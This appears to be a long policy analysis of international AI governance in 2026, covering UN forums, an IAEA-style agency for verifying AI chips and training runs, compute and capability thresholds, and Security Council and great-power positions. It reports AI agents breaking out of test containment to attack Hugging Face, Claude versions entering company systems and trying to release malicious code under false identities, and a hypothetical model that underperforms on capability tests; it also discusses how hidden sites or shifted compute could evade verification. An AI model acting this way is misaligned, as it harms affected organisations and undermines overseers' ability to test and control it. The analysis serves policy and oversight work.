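The Global Dialogue already brings nearly every government together each year. According to Guterres, 111 of the countries at the first Dialogue had never taken part in a discussion on AI. Many of them have small missions in New York, where one diplomat may follow AI along with several other subjects. A special session would give that diplomat another round of drafts to read, most of them written by large delegations.

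A leaders' meeting could still go further than the Dialogue by adopting a decision, and it could cover military AI if leaders gave themselves the mandate. They do not need a special session for that, because they already come to New York every September. In 2027, the Compact's review will follow soon after. The Assembly could set aside a day during that September's visit for leaders to adopt a short text on AI incidents. Ambassadors could prepare the text in the months after the May Dialogue.

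## Proposals for an international institution to set standards and verify them

On 21 September 2026, two months before the Bridgetown summit, Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway and President Alexander Stubb of Finland launched a short appeal for stricter control of the most capable AI models. The appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), makes three demands. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure every region has access to trusted evaluation. UN member states should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

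Twenty-two leaders from 20 states and the European Commission signed the Call at its launch, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. Hindustan Times noted that the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed. WAM (2026) reported that Guterres welcomed the Call that day and repeated its request for an institution. By 20 November, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

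The Call does not specify which thresholds would require states to meet, or who would decide that a model had crossed one. A threshold could be the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, the ability to hack into a bank, or the use of a certain amount of computing power in training. Leaving these points out probably made the text easier to sign, but the institution could not do its main job until someone settled them.

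Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to A News. Researchers often make the same comparison, which is useful because the agency's inspectors have checked a dangerous technology for more than sixty years.

### How nuclear inspectors work

The IAEA checks that states are not diverting nuclear material from power stations and laboratories into weapons. The promise not to do so is in a separate agreement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes this as a division of labour in which the treaty sets out the political commitments and the agency carries out the technical checks.

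The treaty requires every member without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement that gives the agency a right to inspect. The state then declares all its nuclear material and the material's location, and must report at once if it thinks any is missing.

After that, much of the work is bookkeeping. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships 60. It should have 90 left. If inspectors measure 82, then 8 kilograms are missing, which the agency assumes is enough for one bomb.

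Inspectors cannot be at every plant all the time, so they seal containers and leave cameras running between visits. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) lists these methods alongside routine visits and short-notice inspections. Many states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors take samples from the surroundings, because traces in dust can reveal uranium enrichment. Governments drew up the protocol after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while they checked only the material it had declared.

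Inspectors who find something wrong report it to the agency's director general, who takes it to a Board of 35 member states. The Board can find by majority vote that a state has broken its agreement. It then refers the case to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto any penalty.

In 1992, North Korea declared about 90 grams of plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and said it came from a single operation, but the agency's samples showed that the country had separated plutonium several times. North Korea also refused to let inspectors see two more sites. In April 1993, the IAEA's Board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement and referred the case to the Security Council, which called on it to comply. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had detected the false declaration within a year, but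 they could not compel anyone to act on it.

### The same steps for AI

| Step | Counterpart for AI | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards agreement | States let an agency check large AI developers and data centres | Only if the leading AI powers accept inspection |
| Declaration | A register of AI chips, data centres and large training runs | Fairly well, but companies hold the records, so each state needs a law that makes them report |
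| Accounting | Matching each chip to a known site, and its working time to a declared use | Fairly well for chips; badly for finished models, which people can copy |
| Inspection | Visits to data centres, and tests of models before release | Well for hardware, badly for capability |
| Report of a loss | Report of an escape or other serious incident | Well, once states agree on what counts |
| Board's finding | A vote that a state has broken a rule | Well, if the rule is precise |
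| Referral | The Security Council | Equally well, with the same veto |

The first row of the table shows the biggest political obstacle. *The Open-Weight Paradox* recalls the bargain behind the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without the bomb agreed not to acquire it in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament. The five nuclear powers in the treaty accept inspections only voluntarily. An AI agency that exempted the United States and China from mandatory inspections would have few frontier developers left to inspect. The chance to find out what the other is doing might persuade Washington and Beijing to join.

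*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists three common criticisms of comparing AI governance with nuclear governance: that governments do not agree about the dangers of AI as they did about nuclear weapons in 1957, that software is intangible, and that the IAEA has failed. It replies that more than nine in ten UN members belong to the IAEA, whose first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. This reply answers the charge of failure well, and it suggests that states could start with a narrow rule they agree on. But they would probably have less time to extend that rule than the IAEA, which had decades, because AI developers replace their models within months.

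The point about software is more serious. A model with 500 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) takes up about one terabyte if each parameter is stored in two bytes. Someone with a connection of ten gigabits per second could copy it in about 13 minutes. Stolen plutonium leaves a plant with less than its records show, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so a similar check would not reveal the theft.

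### Counting the chips

For this reason, researchers mostly propose monitoring the specialised chips that developers need to train a model. Chips are physical, and very few companies can make the best ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that goes with them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines.

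Koopmanschap and Barten divide an inspectorate's job into tracking new chips, finding hidden ones, and checking that the chips it already monitors are used within the rules. They compared eight proposals for international agreements, seven of which include on-site inspectors. They think an agency could track new chips with existing methods and, as a last resort, shut down a data centre whose use it could not verify.

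Finding hidden chips is harder. Epoch AI has located the data centres that house about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it searched only for large data centres. It has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or to owners nobody has identified.

Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful arithmetic operations a second, a hidden site with 10,000 of them would need 29 days to train a model with 10²⁵ operations and about ten months for one with 10²⁶. A state could probably conceal the shorter run more easily. As developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations, an agency will need to find smaller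 sites. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect detection to fail before the other two tasks do. They left out gaming chips and any legal or political obstacles, so the real prospects for verification are probably somewhat worse.

Some checks could begin without an AI treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes remote video inspections of data centres, and audits of whether exporters know who their customers are. The United States could use these to enforce its own export controls. If they worked, inspectors would have practical experience by the time states negotiated a broader agreement.

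### Checking what the chips are doing

An inspector cannot tell what a chip is computing from its location alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates declared uses of chips from undeclared ones and describes six ways to check both: security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies.

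With the sensors, inspectors could account for computing time much as they account for plutonium. Suppose a company has 20,000 chips and declares a training run that should have kept them busy for 60 of the last 90 days, but its power use shows that they ran for all 90. At the speed assumed above, the chips could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in the unexplained 30 days, enough to train another large, undeclared model. Inspectors could also repeat a small part of the declared run to check whether they get the same result.

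Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of these technologies do not exist yet or have not faced a serious attempt to defeat them. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soonest because they need no new hardware. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are, so they would probably be least useful in a country that imprisons whistleblowers.

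More recent research aims to reduce how much the two sides must trust each other's equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that passes between a data centre and the outside world. The record could give inspectors evidence of how a company used its chips, and might also show that a copy of a model had left the building. Deciding whether a particular use is allowed would remain a separate problem.

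None of this would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was running a test on its own chips, and an inspector would have had no reason to object to how it used them. The danger came from what the agents did during the test, and only OpenAI had records of that. An agency that monitored chips would still need companies to report incidents.

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the other signatories of an open letter of 13 October 2026 want an international body to set standards for containing AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks and to keep a registry of serious incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). They also want developers to isolate such systems from outside networks at first. Arab48 counted 406 signatures and reported that companies would have to notify the body of containment failures, which would later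 be made public. Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, did not sign. He regards the recent incidents mainly as engineering failures, not as evidence of a threat to human existence. Even if he is right, a registry would help engineers learn from such failures.

Testing what a model can do is the hardest part of the nuclear agency's approach to copy. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but AI capability has no physical equivalent. Judging whether a model is hiding a skill may also require understanding that skill very well, whereas counting centrifuges doesn't require comparable expertise. Government evaluators can hire specialists or use other models, but using models would require trusting them.

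### A worked example of a threshold

A training-compute threshold is a limit on the number of operations used to train a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the European Union presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and that a US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶. Developers' own safety frameworks use capability thresholds instead.

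*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that researchers who would prefer to ban dangerous models directly often settle for using the number of operations in a training run as a proxy for danger, because people do not yet understand the dangers well enough to write such a ban.

Suppose states require outside approval for any model that is trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (the compute rule) or that breaks into at least 20 of 40 simulated hospital networks without human help (the capability rule). A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens would therefore take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

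| Hypothetical model | Parameters and tokens | Training operations | Networks broken into during the test | Networks it could break into | Compute rule applies | Capability rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large general model, poor at hacking | 500 billion; 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 12 | 12 | Yes | No |
| Small model specialised in hacking | 70 billion; 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 26 | 26 | No | Yes |
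| Medium model that underperforms when tested | 300 billion; 10 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 9 | 30 | No | No |

The compute rule burdens the large model, which is harmless in this respect, and misses the specialist. Developers can build such a specialist in several ways. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four methods for reaching frontier capability below a training threshold, including adapting a smaller existing model and giving a model much more computing time when it is in use. In the paper's example, a skill that takes 10²⁶ training operations in one design might need only 10²⁴ if the model makes many attempts at each answer. Every threshold examined in the paper counts only training compute, so developers can escape them all by shifting computation from training to use.

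Lowering the limit to 10²⁵ would cover the medium model but still miss the specialist model. The lower limit would also be harder to enforce because a hidden site could finish a run of that size quickly. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that a training threshold works only as long as dangerous models require large, monitored clusters of chips and as long as models below the threshold are harmless. Developers could undermine the first condition by spreading a training run over many small sites.

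The capability rule is closer to what governments care about, but the score is uncertain. A model that can break into 45 per cent of such networks would reach the pass mark of 20 out of 40 by luck about three times in ten. With 400 networks and a pass mark of 200, that would happen about one time in forty. Testing on more networks would not help detect a model that deliberately underperforms. The test also comes late, because evaluators can run it only once the model exists. In July, the dangerous behaviour happened during a test.

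It therefore makes sense to use both. Before training starts, a state can use the number of planned operations to decide which developers must notify an agency and prepare secure tests. The test results can then determine what the developer may do with the model. The agency would also have to test small models built for risky purposes, whatever their training compute.

The Call's signatories would therefore need to agree on a number, the test to use, who runs it, and a deadline for telling other states the result. If a company reported a dangerous score to an agency only when it released its annual safety report, the emergency meeting would come far too late.

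### Aims first, limits later

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a comparison of AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering that found no single perfect model among them. States can consider at least three designs besides a nuclear-style inspectorate.

One proposal is a framework convention with later protocols. The ozone treaties show how this could make thresholds easier to update. Under the Montreal Protocol, members can speed up the phase-out of a chemical already on the list by a two-thirds vote, and the decision binds all members without a new round of ratification. An AI protocol could let its members lower a compute threshold or raise the standard of a test in the same way. Adding a new group of chemicals is slower because it requires an amendment that each state must ratify, and adding a new type of risk to an AI protocol would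 probably work similarly.

The danger is that states join the convention but not its later protocols. The United States ratified the 1992 climate convention but not the Kyoto Protocol, which contained the first binding limits on emissions. The Council of Europe already opened a framework convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it is mainly about human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it lets governments leave out activities that protect national security. A new convention on frontier AI would be of little use with the same exemption, since governments could claim that any frontier model was a security matter.

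### Standards on the aviation model

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that several scholars want to combine features of different agencies, including the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). This UN agency sets safety standards for aircraft, pilots and airports. Each state writes the standards into its own law, or tells ICAO where its rules differ. ICAO then audits the state's regulator, which is responsible for checking the airlines.

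Countries face pressure from other states to meet the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). In 2021 American officials found that Mexico's aviation authority did not meet them, so Mexican airlines could not add new routes to the United States until 2023, when the authority met the standards again. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a similar system for AI. Their International AI Organisation would certify countries whose regulators met its standards, and members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries.

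Auditing regulators would be much less intrusive than the nuclear approach, because an auditor could check whether a regulator tests models properly without ever seeing a model. But it requires a regulator to audit, and the United States currently has no federal licensing system for frontier models. The largest American developers signed a White House accord on safety in September, but it is voluntary and, as Report notes, has no formal enforcement mechanism.

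Aviation is also the best precedent for handling incidents. When an aircraft crashes, the country where it came down usually leads the investigation, and experts from the countries that built and operated it take part. Their task is to prevent another crash, and courts deal with blame separately. According to Arab48, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, who signed the October letter, told Australia's public broadcaster that an AI body could learn from incidents in this way, and that countries could cooperate on reporting without all adopting the same regulations. Xinhua reports that Guterres asked at Bridgetown for transparency about near misses as well as serious incidents. A reporting system could start with near misses, because they are more common than disasters and companies lose less by admitting to them.

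### Agreed prohibitions

A third possibility is to agree first on prohibitions. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Hinton, Bengio and Maria Ressa, supported the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. Its examples of possible prohibitions included putting AI in control of nuclear weapons and building systems that copy themselves without human approval. Gizmodo criticized it for offering only examples and leaving the actual list to governments. The signatories were more definite about the form of an agreement, which they said should include a clear list of prohibitions, verification that others could audit, and an independent body to oversee it.

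The deadline was always ambitious, and governments will almost certainly miss it. On 1 December 2026, with 30 days left, Hungary's technology minister was still proposing that the EU initiate an international agreement, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*.

Prohibitions are easy to explain, and a government gives up nothing by promising not to let AI launch its missiles if it never intended to. But they still need verification. States banned biological weapons in 1972 without creating an inspectorate, and the Soviet Union, which had helped negotiate the treaty, ran a large secret programme for most of the next twenty years. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which reviews agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on exports, concludes that AI agreements will also need robust methods for detecting violations.

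A ban on an action is usually easier to check than a ban on a capability. If states prohibit companies from connecting an untested agent to the internet, an inspector can look at the network. Enforcing a ban on models that *could* copy themselves would require testing whether each model is able to, which again raises the problems of capability testing.

### Secrecy, power and delay

Inspectors who can see a company's model may steal it or pass it to a government. This fear is reasonable, since American intelligence used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping in the 1990s, which damaged trust in the inspectors when it became public. Baker and colleagues suggest using monitoring devices that both sides have examined, which would analyse sensitive data inside a secure facility and report only whether the company had complied. This is a good solution in principle, but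 engineers still have to build the devices. Until they do, inspections will probably have to rely on interviews, power records and visits that reveal less.

Verification could also concentrate power. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a kill switch, a means of disabling chips remotely. Whoever controlled it could shut down another country's hospitals and banks as well as its AI laboratories. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve its use. This would make abuse less likely but slow an emergency shutdown. A government among those parties could also protect its own companies by withholding approval.

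Choosing who runs the institution raises a similar difficulty. More than a third of the seats on the IAEA's Board go to states with the most advanced nuclear technology, and *Governing dual-use technologies* suggests that leading AI states might get permanent seats or extra weight in decisions. This would make them more likely to join. But *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* criticises the nuclear system for giving states without the bomb, and people who live near nuclear plants, too little influence over enforcement. A country whose hospitals lost their records to a foreign company's AI agent would have the same complaint about an AI board run by the states where such companies are based. Giving such countries the right to demand an investigation, even without a seat, would partly meet this objection.

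Companies are likely to argue that checks will slow development. The proposals limit this delay by leaving most developers alone. Baker and colleagues would oversee only the use of thousands of advanced chips for several months, and universities and small companies rarely have that many. Verification could also speed up some work. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to more than a dozen countries partly because it cannot tell what buyers will do with them, and reliable monitoring would allow sales to harmless users. A large developer would still lose time whenever a test took longer than planned, but its competitors would face the same test.

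Some critics think the Call would not slow development enough. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme technological risks, wants every country to license AI companies, hold executives criminally liable for significant harm, and halt work on systems that improve themselves. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) also proposes barring companies from national markets if they do not meet basic safety requirements. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, objects that a global agreement would take too long. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that Europe and the United States could hold developers liable now by enforcing existing European law and laws against hacking.

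Henna Virkkunen, who is responsible for technology at the European Commission, also told Reuters in October that the EU's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. That is doubtful, since the Act may not cover unreleased models like the main one in the July attack. Meanwhile, Germany, Canada and the Call's other signatories could make the independent testing they asked for a condition of selling a frontier model in their countries.

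## The Security Council and the positions of the major powers

The Call's signatories can set conditions only for their own markets. The Security Council could impose a testing or reporting rule on all 193 UN members, but it has made general rules of this kind only a few times, mostly against terrorism, and never for AI.

### From a briefing to a binding rule

The Council's mildest option is to hold a meeting. Experts address the 15 members at a briefing, and other states may also speak at an open debate. Members can also organise informal "Arria-formula" meetings, which do not commit the Council to anything. If all 15 members agree, the Council's president can issue a statement on its behalf. The Council can also recommend a way to settle a dispute. For example, if an AI agent from one country had damaged another country's hospitals, the Council might propose a joint investigation, which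 either government could decline.

Even a non-binding Security Council statement can take hard bargaining. In September 2026, members prepared one on terrorism, their first in five years. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) mentions tense talks over which groups to name and over the statement's language on new technology.

The best model for a binding rule is resolution 1540 of April 2004. A few months earlier, investigators had exposed a network through which the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, and governments feared that terrorists would buy from it next. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the Charter, which covers threats to the peace. It ordered every state to give no help to non-state groups seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to make it a crime for such groups to make or acquire these weapons, and to guard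 related materials and control their export. A committee of Council members collects national reports and connects states that need help with states that offer it. The resolution sets no penalty. More than 180 states have reported at least once, but a report shows only that a law exists and gives little evidence of whether anyone enforces it.

Resolution 1540 already requires every state to have a law against making biological weapons, which applies whether or not the maker used AI. But it does not require states to make AI companies check whether their models would help someone make such a weapon. A new resolution could add that duty and could also require governments to warn one another of serious AI incidents.

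### Why the veto matters more for AI

Resolution 1540 passed unanimously partly because it required little of the permanent members. It restricted terrorists and smugglers but did not limit the five countries' own arsenals, and the United States had proposed it. A similar resolution on frontier AI would mostly restrict American and Chinese companies, and either government could veto it. Because an abstention does not count as a veto, the resolution could pass without support from Washington or Beijing, as long as neither voted against it.

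In 2004, some states complained that the Security Council's 15 members were legislating for all 191 UN member states. A resolution on AI would meet the same objection, although most of the states it bound would have no frontier AI developer to regulate.

The Council would first have to determine that there is a threat to the peace, a phrase it has interpreted broadly. In September 2014 it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, even though no attack had occurred, and urged states to send help. An AI accident that shut down hospitals in several countries could also qualify, but a break-in at one company would be unlikely to.

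The Council also finds it harder to act when it doesn't know who is responsible. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* points out that the Council was built to deal with identifiable actors. Eight days passed between the end of the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's admission that its agents were behind it. If the victim had been a government, it could have blamed the wrong country during that time.

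The same paper says the permanent members do not agree enough to create a Council body for AI. It recommends recurring briefings and a larger role for the experts who already monitor sanctions and conflicts. It suggests that the least contested way to start would be to use AI in conflict prevention and peacekeeping, since permanent members will resist limits on the military AI they are developing. This is realistic, but using AI in the Council's own work would not address the risks of frontier models. Military AI is also the area where the Council could contribute most, because the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue may not deal with it.

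### Three years of meetings

The Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023. The Chinese delegate compared AI without controls to a "runaway horse", while his American counterpart objected to its use for censorship or repression, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. The table's entries for most of the later meetings come from Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025).

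| Date | Organiser or drafter | What took place |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | United Kingdom | First formal meeting on AI |
| December 2023 | Albania and the United Arab Emirates | Informal meeting on hate speech and disinformation |
| October 2024 | Switzerland | Presidential statement on science and technology |
| December 2024 | United States | Second formal meeting |
| April 2025 | Greece, France and South Korea | Informal meeting on safe and trustworthy AI |
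| September 2025 | South Korea | Open debate |
| December 2025 | Slovenia, with Denmark, France and Greece | Joint statement by four members |
| September 2026 | France | Briefing on frontier AI |

Of these texts, the whole Council agreed only to the Swiss one, in which members promised to consider scientific advances more systematically. The four-member statement of December 2025 commits its signatories to follow AI's implications for the Council's work. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* notes that it takes no position on how to govern the technology, because UN members disagree about whether the Council should have any role in governing it. Some members want the Council to anticipate threats, while others prefer the General Assembly and specialised forums. Russia in particular has worried that the Council would pre-empt separate talks on cybersecurity and autonomous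 weapons.

### The briefing of 23 September 2026

France held the Council's rotating presidency in September 2026, which let it choose the subject of a high-level meeting. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, called one on AI and international security and invited Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Yoshua Bengio spoke for the Scientific Panel.

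Barrot later explained the decision in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). He cited the attack on Hugging Face and a second set of incidents, in which versions of Anthropic's Claude entered a company's systems without permission and tried to release malicious code under false identities. The models in both cases were supposed to have no internet access. He added that it would be naive to think governments knew about every such incident.

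According to the Center on International Cooperation, France also argued that AI gives more people access to expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons, which would bring the technology within the Council's remit. This argument is easier to defend because the Council accepted the same reasoning about terrorists and weapons in 2004. The argument about loss of control has less precedent. In The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*, a European diplomat said the key question was whether interacting algorithms could one day trigger a war. If they could, the matter would plainly belong before the Council, but neither set of incidents came close to triggering one.

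The four guests agreed on more than their different interests might suggest. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises what each asked for. Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Altman wanted common measures of what models can do, fast reporting, and secure channels for warning the operators of power grids and other essential services. Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and then adding ways for states to verify one another's commitments. Delangue would go furthest on disclosure and require companies to share the full record of what an agent did.

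Delangue disagreed with the others mainly about the greatest danger, which he told the Council was an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. His remedy was more open-source AI. That would help a hospital defend itself, but it would also give attackers the same tools, and nobody can recall a model once others have copied it. His company hosts open models, so it would gain from this remedy, just as OpenAI and Anthropic might gain from safety rules that smaller rivals could not afford.

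The meeting seems to have ended without a resolution or an agreed statement. Barrot called it the first step in an effort to regulate that would take time but was irreversible. "Irreversible" is too strong, because the American government had already reversed its position on AI at the UN within two years.

### The United States

In March 2024 the United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote, and that December its secretary of state, Antony Blinken, chaired the Council's second meeting on the subject. But in September 2025, under President Trump, the American delegate told the Council that his country would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* reports that he also listed fixation on "so-called 'existential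 risks'" among the dangers to progress.

Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States would encourage AI, "not rein it in", and that the Department of Justice would watch it closely. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that he wanted the UN to help countries build their own expertise by sharing good practice. Kratsios has a point, since few governments could check whether a developer was obeying a complicated rule. But many countries are too small to build that expertise alone, which is an argument for shared testing.

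The United States still takes part in talks that give nobody authority over it. It sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, to the first Global Dialogue, where she spoke about adoption and economic growth. It also leads its own groups, including Pax Silica, a partnership on technology supply chains. According to Tanner and colleagues, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement on AI opportunities at a Pax Silica summit in June 2026. Under a US executive order of the same month, developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order expressly rules out licensing.

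### China and its own organisation

China voted for the Scientific Panel and, in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, supported talks within the UN on an international AI institution. In September 2026 its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, asked the Council for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He also said that development and security deserved equal weight, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. This position appeals to developing countries, most of which want access to AI at least as much as protection from its risks.

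China is also building an organisation outside the UN. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries, or 15 per cent of UN members, signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai. As of August 2026, officials said that work to set it up was accelerating, with a tentative headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials describe it as a place to cooperate on innovation, so it need not compete with the UN on safety. It would become a rival if it set technical standards that its members adopted in place of shared ones.

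China has so far given up little by supporting the UN. American opposition makes a binding agreement unlikely, so China can favour one without having to say whether it would let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

The United States and China have had more success in direct talks. Officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November President Biden and President Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that when Trump received Xi in September 2026, Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. They then agreed on a new dialogue and the incident channel. Washington can join such talks more easily than a UN process because neither side has to accept a majority's view. If the two countries ever agreed on a rule,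 they could take it to the Security Council, though Russia could still veto it.

### The other powers

Russia's deputy ambassador told the Council in September 2026 that human control over AI was essential but that each state should decide how to secure it. He also wanted governments to conduct international talks and reach decisions by consensus, which would reduce the role of companies and give every government a veto. Russia and the United States thus reach much the same conclusion about global rules, although Russia mainly stresses sovereignty and the United States innovation.

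Britain and France are the permanent members most open to common rules. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, asked for rigorous testing, for governments to be able to see what AI companies are doing, and for stronger defences against misuse. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he said Britain was working towards a single set of global principles and standards. President Macron wants every region to be able to audit AI models independently, but he told the Assembly that France would take part in the race to build them. A country can do both, though a government that has invested in a national developer will find it harder to delay that developer's next model.

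The European Union has no vote in the Assembly or the Council. At the Global Dialogue, its representative, Roberto Viola, asked for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. By then, the EU had postponed its AI Act's rules for high-risk uses by 16 months, so it faces the same competitive pressure.

Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told the Assembly in 2026 that a few companies were running "a race with no ethical boundaries" and bypassing the UN. India is more cautious about regulation, and its government decided in 2025 that existing laws were enough for now.

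Smaller states want rules partly because they expect others to hold the power. In the Council's 2025 debate, Panama called urgently for an international regulatory framework. Sierra Leone's foreign minister wanted one that would limit the harm a few countries and companies could do to everyone else. Algeria's foreign minister said that Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people but 1 per cent of its capacity to store and process data. A rule that only restricted frontier models would not narrow that gap.

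### What the general debate shows

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's 2026 debate, compared with five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The total exceeds the UN's membership because observers also speak. Gill's count of 135 countries is slightly higher, and the two counts may differ in how they treat passing mentions. By either count, about two-thirds of the speakers raised the subject.

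Not all of the 128 states that raised AI were asking for rules. The count presumably includes Trump's rejection of a "globalist scheme". South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, talked mainly about sharing the benefits and offered to host a global AI hub. A better measure of demand for control is the number of states backing the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which was 32 by November, a quarter of those that raised AI. That figure is probably too low, since some of the others may want rules but dislike that text. Most governments now want a say in the matter but have not agreed on what they want.

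### Can others act without Washington and Beijing?

A limit on AI training would have little effect if neither the United States nor China accepted it, because most of the computing power is in those two countries. A limit on military AI that neither accepted would also have little effect, because foreign market regulators have no authority over it.

Smaller states can evidently create a norm that affects a great power, even one that has not joined their treaty. More than 160 states joined the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, while the United States, China and Russia stayed out. The United States nonetheless almost stopped using such mines and for years moved its policy closer to the treaty. But such a norm may weaken when governments feel threatened. In 2024 the United States approved sending some mines to Ukraine, and five European countries near Russia have since left the treaty.

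Market access gives them more leverage over AI than they had with the mine treaty. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for makers of general-purpose models, or 1.5 billion dollars for a company with revenue of 50 billion. When the EU published a code of practice in 2025 to help companies comply, most of the leading American developers signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, although their own government had not asked for it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

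How far such a rule spreads depends on whether companies can comply with it only where it applies. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, who named this influence the "Brussels effect", argues that it is strongest when making separate versions of a product is impractical. A developer that tests whether a model could help someone make biological weapons only has to do this once, so customers everywhere benefit. But the developer can also delay the model's release in Europe or withhold it there, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024. The rule then puts Europeans at a disadvantage. They may also face retaliation, since Trump threatened tariffs in 2025 against countries whose digital regulations he considered unfair to American companies.

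Standards and testing can influence companies abroad when those companies want the tester's help. The British institute examines unreleased American models because developers value its expertise. China's Academy of Information and Communications Technology launched an initiative in July 2026 to pool testing resources internationally. Such work can change how a company builds a model, but only while the company cooperates.

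AI developers are hardest to influence from abroad before they release a model, and the EU's rules may not cover that stage. California's law covers part of it by requiring large developers to report to the state on catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. The state adopted the law without waiting for federal or Security Council action.

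## What the UN would have to reform

UN reforms differ in how many governments must agree to them. The Secretary-General can appoint an envoy on his own authority, but giving the Trusteeship Council a new role would require the consent of 129 states, including all five permanent members of the Security Council.

### Changes that leave the Charter alone

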